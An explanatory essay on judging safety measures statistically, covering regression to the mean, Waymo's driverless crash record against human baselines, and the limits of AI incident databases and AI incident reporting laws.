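Authorities usually treat a junction because it has just had a lot of crashes. Some of these junctions are dangerous, but others have only had bad luck, and their crashes will probably fall even if nobody does anything. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it can make a treatment look more effective than it is.

Suppose a junction had 9 crashes in three years, while similar junctions average 4. The council installs new signals, and the junction has 5 crashes in the next three years. The council announces a 44% fall in crashes.

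To judge the signals, it needs to know how many crashes the junction would have had without them. Nine is too high a guess, because the council chose the junction for its bad record. Four is too low, since a junction with 9 crashes is probably worse than average. An empirical Bayes estimate takes a weighted average of the two. With a weight of 0.6 on similar junctions and 0.4 on the junction's own record, the expected number is

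0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.

The fall from 6 to 5 is 17%, well under half of what the council announced.

The weight comes from data about the similar junctions. In the standard model it is m/(m + v), where m is their average number of crashes and v is the variance of their true long-run averages. If all the junctions were equally dangerous, v would be 0 and the weight would be 1, since any difference in their records would be luck. The more their true averages differ, the more a junction's own record counts. Here m is 4, and a weight of 0.6 means v is about 2.7. The engineer Ezra Hauer did much to bring the method into road safety, where it is now standard.

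Even the 17% reduction is weak evidence of an effect at a single junction. A junction where 6 crashes are expected would have 5 or fewer about 45% of the time without any treatment. The same reduction across a hundred such junctions, with 500 crashes recorded where 600 were expected, would be hard to explain by chance.

Britain's speed cameras are the best-known case in which correcting for regression to the mean shrank a claim. A four-year evaluation for the government in 2005 found that 42% fewer people were killed or seriously injured at camera sites after the cameras arrived. But the rules directed cameras to places with a recent record of serious collisions. An appendix to the same evaluation attributed more of the fall in fatal and serious collisions at a sample of urban sites to regression to the mean than to the cameras.

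Mountain, Hirst and Maher (2005), in *Are Speed Enforcement Cameras More Effective Than Other Speed Management Measures?*, made similar corrections on roads with a limit of 30 miles per hour. Cameras still reduced injury collisions by 22%, but their effect on fatal and serious collisions was no longer statistically significant. Serious collisions are rare enough that a study can easily miss a real effect, so this result doesn't prove that cameras fail to prevent them. Cameras probably work, but the 42% figure should never have been used as the headline estimate of their effect.

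### Do safer cars make drivers careless?

Drivers who feel safer may drive faster, and the extra crashes then offset some of the benefit. All these methods can miss this effect, which researchers call risk compensation. Double-pair comparison can't detect it because it measures only how well a belt protects someone once a crash has begun, not whether belts lead to more crashes. In calculating the total, Kahane likewise assumes that people would have driven the same way without any of the safety features.

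In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that riskier driving had cancelled almost all the benefit of new federal safety standards. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without the standards. Peltzman fitted a model to death rates from before the standards, projected it to 1972, and found that actual deaths were no lower than projected. His figures also suggested that the standards had saved some drivers' lives but led to more pedestrian deaths.

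Peltzman looked for the standards' effect too early. Many cars on the road in 1972 were older than the standards, and few people wore belts. Kahane later estimated, assuming no compensation at all, that safety technology prevented only about 5% of occupant deaths that year. Peltzman was right that the predicted 20% had not appeared. But a benefit of 5% would have been hard to distinguish from none in a model of national death rates, at a time when millions of baby boomers were learning to drive.

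The belt laws are a better test because they changed behaviour quickly. If belted drivers had taken enough extra risks to cancel the benefit, deaths among them would not have fallen. In Britain they fell sharply, and across the 11 countries and provinces they fell about as much as NHTSA's crash data predicted. The extra risk could still fall on other people. Deaths among British pedestrians and cyclists did rise after the 1983 law, and the geographer John Adams took this as evidence of compensation. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Einav (2003) tested the idea with data from every American state. They found no significant evidence that belts made driving more dangerous for others. But they also found that belts saved significantly fewer lives than NHTSA estimated, so the official totals may be too high even if Peltzman was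 wrong.

Few researchers now argue that riskier driving cancels out the entire benefit of seat belts, though partial compensation remains plausible and probably depends on the measure. In a trial in Munich in the 1980s, taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes drove more aggressively than colleagues without them and had about as many accidents. Drivers may compensate more for better brakes than for belts because they can feel the brakes working every time they stop, while a belt does nothing noticeable until a crash.

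### What roads have that AI lacks

Road deaths are common, which makes them easy to study. There are about 39,000 a year, so a 5% fall means almost 2,000 fewer deaths, far more than chance would produce. Some harms from general-purpose AI, such as attacks with a weapon that a chatbot helped to design, are so rare that we can learn little from counting them. If a harm happens four times a year on average, a safeguard that halves it would bring the average down to two. But even without the safeguard, almost a quarter of years would have two or fewer.

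Road deaths are also easy to define and count. A chatbot can contribute to harms as varied as suicide, fraud and delusion, and even the clinicians who graded replies for OpenAI often disagreed about which ones were acceptable. When the harm is clear, its cause may still be unknown. Police record whether a dead driver wore a seat belt, but no official routinely records whether someone who died by suicide had been talking to a chatbot, or which safeguards the chatbot had.

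The government publishes its own estimates of miles driven, the measure of exposure, so a carmaker can't choose the denominator of its crash rate. But only AI companies know how many conversations their chatbots have. Conversations also vary in risk far more than miles do, so a million requests for homework help would make the overall rate of harm look reassuringly low.

AI models can change much faster than the cars on the road, and this difference may be the hardest to overcome. By 2012 every new American car had electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, but only about a fifth of the cars on the road did. For years, cars with and without it drove on the same roads in the same weather, so researchers could compare them. Kahane still had to leave out some newer technologies because too few crashes had accumulated. An AI company can move all its users to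 a new model in a day and change it again two months later, as OpenAI did in 2025. A model may no longer exist by the time anyone has counted the injuries it contributed to.

A company could preserve a comparison group by switching a safeguard on for randomly chosen users first. It should be especially wary of judging a safeguard introduced after a bad month by the results that follow. Companies, like councils, tend to act when the numbers are at their worst, so the numbers may improve even if the safeguard does nothing. Driverless cars avoid most of these difficulties because they operate on public roads, where people have counted crashes for a century.

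## What the public crash record of driverless cars shows

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and has since expanded to cities including San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars hurt people much less often per mile than human drivers do. Outsiders can check most of the arithmetic behind that claim because federal rules require companies to report crashes, Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage, and police records provide a baseline for human drivers.

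### Crashes, miles and police records

NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. California has required similar reports from companies testing there since 2014. The current federal version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers crashes on public roads if the automated system was engaged at impact or in the 30 seconds before it. A company has five days to report a crash that killed someone, sent anyone to hospital, set off an airbag, led to a vehicle being towed, or involved a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. It must report lesser crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the driverless car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. Failing to report properly can cost a company up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

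NHTSA publishes the reports every month. For each crash in its own count, Waymo lists NHTSA's report number and the type of harm, so anyone who suspects a mistake can look up the report and redo the sum. These are the latest results, which cover all its driverless miles through June 2026 and include crashes that were someone else's fault:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human baseline, per million miles | Approximate number of crashes, Waymo against baseline |
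|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 against 58 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 against 437 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 against 1,024 |

The first row is a reduction of 95%, and the other two are reductions of 82%.

The human baseline needs adjusting because people often don't call the police after a crash. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so 68 police reports represent about 100 crashes, and Waymo raises the baseline for injuries to match. A sceptic can remove the adjustment, which lowers the baseline from 3.77 to 2.56 and puts Waymo's rate 74% below it instead of 82%. The other two baselines don't have this adjustment.

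Waymo also adjusts for where its cars drive. Suppose people in a city have 2 injury crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 7 downtown, and do 80% of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is 3. A taxi service that does 80% of its driving downtown should be compared with a baseline of 6, because that is how often people would crash if they drove where the taxis do. Waymo publishes the geographical data behind this adjustment. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the public figures for human mileage are annual averages.

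A subtler mistake is to confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless fleet's rate is a crashed-vehicle rate, because its mileage leaves out the other car's. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a fleet's rate with the 1.9 figure would make the fleet look about 1.7 times as dangerous as it is.

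Researchers at Waymo and elsewhere drew up the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist to prevent mistakes in these comparisons. Under the checklist, researchers should reconcile the different ways in which people and companies report crashes, and state crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. Suppose one system drives 1 million miles per crash, compared with 750,000 for people, and another drives 500,000, compared with 250,000 for people. Both systems drive 250,000 more miles per crash than people do, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

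### The insurers' count

Waymo chose which outcomes to measure and built its own baseline, so a count by another organization is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, published one in July 2026.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, began with 1,692 reports that companies had sent to NHTSA about incidents between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They discarded about a quarter of these because the car was not on a public road, a person was driving it, or the incident was not really a crash, as when a parking gate came down on a car. They then read the descriptions of the other 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, disregarding the cars' expensive sensors and well-known company names. They decided that a reasonable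 person would or might have reported 22% of them. Waymo's cars were in 89 of these crashes, 64 of them with no human driver aboard.

Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles in that period, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 900,509 police-reported crashes in about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million, according to the trade magazine Collision Repair Mag. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, but because it is based on only 64 crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 60% and 76% due to chance alone.

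Deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report is subjective, but errors of judgement are unlikely to explain the result. The researchers would have had to wrongly dismiss about 140 driverless Waymo crashes, more than twice as many as they counted, to erase the difference. They also had to rely on Waymo's own mileage figures. Its cars would have been no safer than people if Waymo had driven only 16 million of the 50 million miles it claimed.

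The two counts agree less well city by city:

| Change in crash rate against human drivers | Waymo, injury crashes, through June 2026 | Teoh and colleagues, police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All cities studied | 82% lower | 68% lower |
| Phoenix | 71% lower | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 65% lower | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 90% lower | 35% lower |
| Austin | 84% lower | 4% higher |

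Much of the overall gap probably arises because Waymo's column counts only crashes that injured someone, while the other also includes crashes that only damaged vehicles. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an 81% reduction in injury crashes alone, almost exactly what Waymo found. The periods also differ, since more than four-fifths of Waymo's driverless miles came after the IIHS study ended.

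In San Francisco, the choice of baseline probably matters most. Teoh and colleagues used crash and mileage figures for the whole urban area, without adjusting for where Waymo drove within it. Waymo's baseline gives more weight to the streets its taxis use most, and is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.49 in Los Angeles. If the taxis spent most of their time in the densest parts of the city, the IIHS baseline was too low for them and 35% understates the benefit. But the accuracy of the 90% figure depends on Waymo's adjustment.

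The Austin result means very little because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. Human drivers with the study's average crash rate would have had about two crashes over that distance, so one crash more or fewer would have changed the result completely. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in the city.

### Compared with which driver?

The human baseline includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Someone who drives sober and pays attention might reasonably ask whether a Waymo is safer than they are.

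Waymo answers that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. It also argues that the average driver is the right comparison for measuring the effect on today's roads. That comparison suits a city deciding whether to allow driverless taxis, but it doesn't help the careful driver much. As a rough calculation, if removing impaired drivers would remove a third of injury crashes and hardly any miles, the baseline would fall to 2.51, and Waymo's rate would still be 73% lower. Impaired drivers would have to account for 82% of all injury crashes for sober drivers to match Waymo's rate. An unusually careful driver may still do better than the average sober one, but nobody has measured by how much.

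Waymo's cars are also newer than the ones people typically drive. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared injury claims over 25 million driverless miles with those of human drivers. Waymo had 92% fewer claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

Crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, so taxis travelling empty between fares, with nobody inside to hurt, don't seem to explain the fall in injury crashes.

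I would be wary, though, of treating the difference as a count of crashes avoided.

On 24 September, Waymo (2026) estimated that its cars had prevented 841 injury crashes. The estimate assumes that an average human driver would otherwise have driven every mile they drove. If people would have driven only half of those miles, and made the other trips by bus or not at all, the total would be about 330. Waymo's cars would cause more injury crashes than they prevented only if they drove more than five miles for each mile of human driving they replaced.

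### The missing miles

Outsiders cannot do the same calculation for Waymo's competitors, whose mileage is not public. Teoh and colleagues found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that has since closed its driverless taxi programme, and 10 involving Zoox, which Amazon owns. Those counts could mean excellent or terrible crash rates, depending on how far the cars drove. Because a company with a bad record can withhold its mileage, Waymo's results are no guide to the rest of the industry.

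NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026), NHTSA rejected proposals to add mileage and described the order as an early-warning system for defects that was not designed for comparing technologies. The agency can still demand mileage during an investigation. The order expires in April 2028 unless NHTSA turns it into a regulation, as it plans to do.

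That position is reasonable for an agency looking for defects, but it leaves the public dependent on each company's goodwill. Even the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association that complains about the burden of reporting, says that crash data are of limited use without the miles driven or the number of vehicles. Two proposals in Congress would require companies to report mileage. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes one, the SELF DRIVE Act, which would make manufacturers report it every quarter for at least five years. The other, according to Senator Markey's office, would also make companies report unplanned stoppages.

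Better crash reports would help too. Teoh and colleagues warn that reading every incident description by hand is unsustainable. Their data covered 977 incidents over three and a half years, while NHTSA now expects about 5,400 reports a year on automated driving systems.

The 2025 amendment also lets some minor injuries go uncounted. If another driver bumps a Waymo from behind, causing less than $1,000 of damage, and someone has a sore neck but doesn't go to hospital, the order's wording no longer requires Waymo to report the crash. The number of uncounted injuries is probably small, because sensors are expensive and even a light bump can cause more than $1,000 of damage, but collisions from behind are common among the crashes Waymo still has. The amendment doesn't affect the figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments.

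### Too few miles to judge deaths

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. The American road death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. If driverless cars had the same rate, the chance of no deaths in n million miles would be e^(−0.0109n). That chance falls to 5% at 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

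Waymo has now driven 271.3 million miles, almost exactly the first of those distances. At the 2025 national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, with a 5% chance of none. But Waymo's record includes at least one fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in one of the other vehicles. Cars as deadly as the average would have had one death or none about 20% of the time, so the record isn't yet enough to tell whether Waymo's cars are less deadly. The comparison is also rough, since the national rate includes freeways and counts people killed, not vehicles involved.

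Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles to judge deaths, and reports them together with serious injuries. It had three such crashes where 58 were expected. That difference is very unlikely to be luck, and even a generous allowance for chance leaves a reduction of about 85%. Deaths have probably fallen as well. But a car that avoids most ordinary collisions could still fail badly in some rare situation, which might occur very few times in a few hundred million miles.

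Kalra and Paddock's larger distances are those needed to detect small improvements. If driverless cars cut deaths by 80%, a billion miles would probably be enough to show it, because they would be involved in about two deaths over that distance, compared with about 11 for average drivers.

### Failures that an average hides

In July 2026, NHTSA complained that driverless vehicles were entering emergency scenes and blocking ambulances. *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (Popa, 2026) reports that the agency gave developers until the end of the month to present solutions. The agency's head saw a "clear pattern", according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). If a driverless taxi delays an ambulance without hitting anyone, a patient might die, but the crash rate would not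 change.

The public crash record also omits near misses. In December 2025, Waymo announced a software recall after its cars drove past stopped school buses. Passing a stopped school bus when no child is crossing harms nobody, but a regulator would want to know about it before a child is hit. NHTSA has declined to require reports of near misses, citing the burden on companies.

A fault can cause crashes while barely changing the average crash rate. If a defect led to five extra injury crashes over Waymo's whole history, the company's injury crash rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles.

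Human drivers also block ambulances and pass school buses, but nobody publishes how often they do. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, complains that the public has expected driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deadly record of human drivers. This is a fair objection to banning the cars over a few alarming incidents, but the incidents still deserve attention because a company can correct a software fault in its whole fleet, which nobody can do with human drivers. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the federal government is developing safety requirements for how these vehicles behave on the road.

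### What made the cars safer?

The crash record compares human drivers with Waymo's entire operation. Waymo's cars have many sensors, obey speed limits, are never driven drunk, and can get help from remote staff in confusing situations. Waymo also chooses where they operate. We can't tell from the crash rate how much each of these factors contributed to it.

Compared with the baseline, Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which make up almost half of those that remain. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. The cars seem best at avoiding the collisions they have most control over, though that could be due to better sensors, more cautious software or both.

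Comparing software versions would reveal more, but Waymo combines all its releases because dividing the miles would leave too few crashes in each group. Suppose it ran two versions for 20 million miles each, and the new one had half the old one's rate of injury crashes. Waymo would expect about 13 injury crashes with the old version and 7 with the new. Two identical versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. Outsiders would have even more trouble, because companies can ask NHTSA to keep the software version confidential.

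The effect of regulation is even harder to isolate. The Standing General Order may have made companies more careful, but it has applied nationwide since 2021, so there is no comparison group of American driverless cars whose developers did not have to report crashes.

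## What counts of AI incidents can and cannot show

Companies must report crashes involving driverless cars, but for most other AI systems, no one has to report harm to people. The public relies instead on lists that researchers compile, mostly from the news. These lists show what can go wrong, but they are a poor guide to whether safety measures are working, because the number of recorded incidents can rise while the harm falls.

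### Lists made from news stories

Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, started the AI Incident Database in 2018 so that AI developers could learn from one another's failures, as airlines do. Members of the public submit cases, and editors decide which to include. By 13 October 2025, the database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, 2026). A report is usually a news article, so the number of reports partly measures journalists' interest in the incidents.

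The OECD launched its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor in 2023. It uses software to search the web for news about AI incidents and classify what it finds. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reports that the monitor's count rose by almost 50% between April and October 2025.

The two projects define an incident differently, so any comparison of their totals has to allow for the difference. The AI Incident Database includes events in which an AI system allegedly harmed people, property or the environment, or nearly did. The OECD calls an event an incident only if the AI system led to harm, directly or indirectly, and uses "hazard" for events that could plausibly have led to harm. If a delivery robot stopped just short of a child, the AI Incident Database would count it as an incident and the OECD would count it as a hazard.

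Entries in either list can also represent very different amounts of harm. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged American users to harm themselves, or failed to discourage them. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person. For 2025 they found 12, which they estimated to cover between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

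Chatbots almost certainly did not become 5,000 times as harmful in a year. Only six of the 12 entries for 2025 were about individual people. Three described safety tests, which had no victims, and the other three each covered many users. One of these drew on a statement by OpenAI about its own users, so a company can greatly increase the recorded harm just by publishing an estimate.

Mengesha and colleagues treat the counts in AI incident databases as a lower limit on harms, since the true number can't be smaller than the number recorded. This is sensible if someone has checked the entries. A single well-documented case can also prove that a kind of harm is possible. But the lower limit can rise from one year to the next just because people looked harder.

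### Three numbers in one

The number of recorded incidents is the product of three other numbers:

recorded incidents = harm per use × amount of use × share of harms reported.

Suppose a company improves its chatbot's safeguards, so the number of people the chatbot harms falls from 1,000 one year to 800 the next. In the first year, 10% of the cases reach a database. In the second year, a famous lawsuit makes journalists more interested, and 20% reach it. Recorded incidents rise from 100 to 160, so a newspaper could truthfully report a 60% increase even though harm fell by 20%.

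Use may also have changed. If people had 10 million conversations with the chatbot in the first year and 20 million in the second, harm fell from 100 to 40 cases per million conversations. The safeguards may therefore have worked very well, but someone who sees only the two recorded totals can't tell whether that happened or the chatbot became 60% more dangerous while use and reporting stayed the same.

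The OECD monitor's increase of almost 50% has the same problem. A similar rise in either AI use or press coverage would produce it even if the danger per use stayed the same.

Some safety measures directly change the share of incidents that get reported. A law that makes companies report incidents should increase the number of reports, at least at first. If legislators judged the law by that number, they might repeal it even though it had increased reporting as they intended.

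As with road deaths, a count that misses some cases can still show a trend if the share reported stays about the same. Mengesha and colleagues therefore trust trends more than absolute numbers. But it is hard to know whether the share has stayed the same, particularly when the count is based on news reports.

### A test on driverless cars

California requires companies testing driverless cars to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared those collision reports, month by month, with the driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database. The collision reports provide a much better count than the database, which is based on news reports. They say the comparison covers 85 months, but the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.

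The correlation between the two counts was only 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Journalists might have taken time to notice collisions, so the researchers also shifted one series by up to six months. The correlation was highest with a two-month delay, but it was still only 0.199 and not statistically significant.

They then asked whether the two sources would at least lead a regulator to the same broad conclusion. They defined six phases that a type of harm might pass through, from no recorded cases, through rapid growth, to rare and under control. A fixed rule assigned each month to a phase, based on whether incidents were high or low and whether they were rising. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore

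(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062,

where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

That result is slightly less damning than it looks. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, and the rule put those months in the "no recorded cases" phase. California's reports never fell into that phase, so the sources could not have agreed in those months. Small numbers also explain part of the weak correlation. The database recorded at most four incidents a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions. Even an unbiased sample that small would correlate only weakly with the full record.

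But journalists don't report a representative sample of incidents. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet, and Cruise suspended operations. Its collisions in the California record fell from six to eight a month to almost none. In the AI Incident Database, driverless-car incidents rose slightly over the following six months. The increase was small enough to be chance, but anyone relying on the database would have missed the effect of taking one of the two largest fleets off the road.

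Even the California figures need careful interpretation. Cruise's collisions fell because its cars stopped driving, not because they drove more safely. To distinguish less driving from safer driving, Abraham and colleagues divided the database's incidents by the miles companies had driven in California. From December 2020 to November 2024, there were 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 per million miles. The rate fell by about 0.023 a month, or roughly 1.1 over the four years, which would be a large improvement if it were real.

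The trend may not be real. Its p-value was 0.274, so a trend at least that strong would appear by chance about 27% of the time if the rate had not changed. The incidents also came from several places, while the miles came only from California. Abraham and colleagues suggest that growth in driving, rather than rising danger, explains the number of incidents. Waymo's much larger record also suggests this, and they may well be right, but 39 incidents are too few to establish it.

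The researchers think that people who know an industry can learn more from the database by reading the incidents than by counting them. From the stories alone, the researchers identified Waymo's arrival on California's roads and Cruise's expansion in 2022 and withdrawal in 2023. This is a strength of the database, but they assumed that companies seldom make their cars more dangerous, so that changes in incidents mostly reflect changes in mileage. Someone who wants to know whether the cars have become safer can't make that assumption.

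### Deepfakes and the trouble with substitutes for use

Nobody has to report deepfakes, which are fake images, videos and voices made with AI, and nobody knows how many there are. Abraham and colleagues studied deepfakes to see what a database can reveal without records like California's.

Researchers found 296 deepfake incidents between March 2017 and September 2025. The average was 0.3 a month or less until early 2022, and 6.5 a month after that. To estimate how much people were using the technology, they counted the stars, a kind of bookmark, on eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each star lost half its weight every two years. The researchers also adjusted for public attention, which they measured by how often people searched Google for "deepfake".

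After these adjustments, the risk rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The rise still appeared when the method was changed in various ways, although its date moved by several months. The cause is less clear, because the paper links the rise to the release of two face-swapping programs, including one called Roop, but its appendix says that Roop set off a boom in 2023.

Stars are a weak measure of use. A programmer can star a program without running it, and a criminal can make a thousand fake videos without starring anything. The star index also covers only eight programs and leaves out commercial apps. These weaknesses matter most at the end of the period, from February to September 2025. Recorded incidents then reached 13.2 a month, about twice the average of the previous two years, yet the adjusted risk fell almost to its long-run average because the star index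 had grown so much. The researchers leave open whether deepfakes had become less harmful per use or stars had grown faster than use.

Abraham and colleagues also looked for the effects of 22 laws, company policies and other initiatives. The best result was for TikTok, which tightened its policy in August 2020. The adjusted risk was 1.78 standard deviations lower in the three months after the change than in the three months before (p = 0.002). They conclude that rules work when they apply to a platform that carries many deepfakes, while international declarations do little.

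That conclusion is plausible, but the TikTok result barely supports it. The database was recording about 0.3 deepfake incidents a month at the time, so a three-month period would typically contain about one, and one more or fewer could change the result substantially. The count also wasn't limited to incidents on TikTok. The same method gives a rise of 1.77 standard deviations, also statistically significant, after Facebook launched a contest in December 2019 to improve deepfake detection. The contest is unlikely to have caused that rise.

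The twentyfold rise in recorded incidents is much harder to dismiss. Deepfakes almost certainly do more harm in total now than in 2020, but we can't tell from the database whether any particular policy slowed the increase.

News reports can overstate this kind of evidence. Early in 2026, the AI Incident Database published a blog post saying that deepfake fraud had become "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale, according to Abraham and colleagues. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, lists the Guardian's story among the database's achievements and calls the database the world's standard measure of AI harms. The paper McGregor co-wrote testing the database against California's records is a better guide to what the database measures.

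### What aviation does

If news reports are a poor sample, one alternative is to ask the people involved to report incidents themselves. American aviation has done this since the 1970s. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, the pilot Gabriel Accascina describes flying into restricted airspace near a Californian airport. Air traffic control had told Accascina to remain clear, but another radio call drowned out part of the instruction, and Accascina took it as clearance to enter. Nobody was hurt, and no journalist would have written about it. But the same misunderstanding could kill people another time, so Accascina reported it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

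The system gives pilots good reasons to be honest. NASA, which runs it, can't punish them. It removes names from the reports, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish pilots, has agreed not to use the reports against them, with some exceptions. Pilots who report promptly also get limited immunity for accidental violations. The system has received more than 2 million reports, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025).

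NASA's aviation reporting system is hard to copy. American railways set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing to take part, since they compete fiercely and already keep a lot of technical information to themselves. A reader of Accascina's article pointed out that air traffic controllers can see a plane in the wrong place whether or not the pilot reports it, but an AI regulator usually has no comparable way to detect unreported incidents.

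Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine American industries and identified seven choices that designers face: the system's purpose, who reports to whom, which kinds of incident count, whether near misses count, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report arrives. The purpose affects most of the other choices. A system for learning from incidents should protect people so that they admit mistakes. It can seldom also hold companies to account well, because that requires the power to punish, and people admit less to someone who might fine them. Wei and Heim suggest running separate systems, as aviation does. Dixon and Frase (2024) also favour a mixture in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*.

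Who receives reports can matter as much as any legal duty. In a European survey that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product told the shop or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time. A government that waited for chatbot users to write in would probably miss most of what they told the company.

Compulsory reporting can reduce harm as well as measure it. Wei and Heim describe a study by Kesari of American laws that made companies tell state attorneys general about data breaches. Consumers' complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Kesari's method is worth copying because it judged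 the laws by consumers' complaints, which companies could not reduce by reporting fewer breaches.

A count of confidential reports cannot show on its own whether incidents are becoming more common. If pilots send NASA twice as many reports of misheard instructions, they may be mishearing more, flying more or trusting NASA more. The public can tell that flying has become safer because the government separately records accidents and the amount of flying. As McGregor told Bloomberg Government, it knows "on a per mile basis how safe it is to fly".

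### Who has to report AI incidents now

A few governments have begun to require reports about AI, but the rules cover different harms and none gives the public much to count.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What companies must report | Who receives the reports | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | No duty to publish reports or totals |
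| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems, such as some hiring software | Originally due in August 2026; the European Commission proposed a delay | Serious incidents | National authorities | No duty to publish reports or totals |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Catastrophic harm, some security breaches and losses of control | The state's Office of Emergency Services | No individual reports; an anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
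| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California | A state office | No duty to publish individual reports |

The EU's definition of a serious incident includes deaths, serious damage to health or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. Its code of practice, which developers of the most powerful models can sign to show that they are complying, gives them two to 15 days to make a first report, depending on the harm. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the definition leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. They add that the two kinds of EU report go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine them.

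California's law has a much higher threshold, defining a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If a powerful chatbot contributed to one user's suicide, its developer might have to tell the EU but probably not California. California's first summary could therefore report no catastrophes, which would reveal very little about ordinary harm. China has a different kind of duty, which since 2023 has required providers of generative AI to tell the government about illegal content, according to Wei and Heim.

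The United States has no general law requiring companies to disclose AI incidents. Companies may still have to disclose one under older rules, for instance if it exposes personal data (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Anyone can read those disclosures, but a chatbot could injure many people without its company having to make one.

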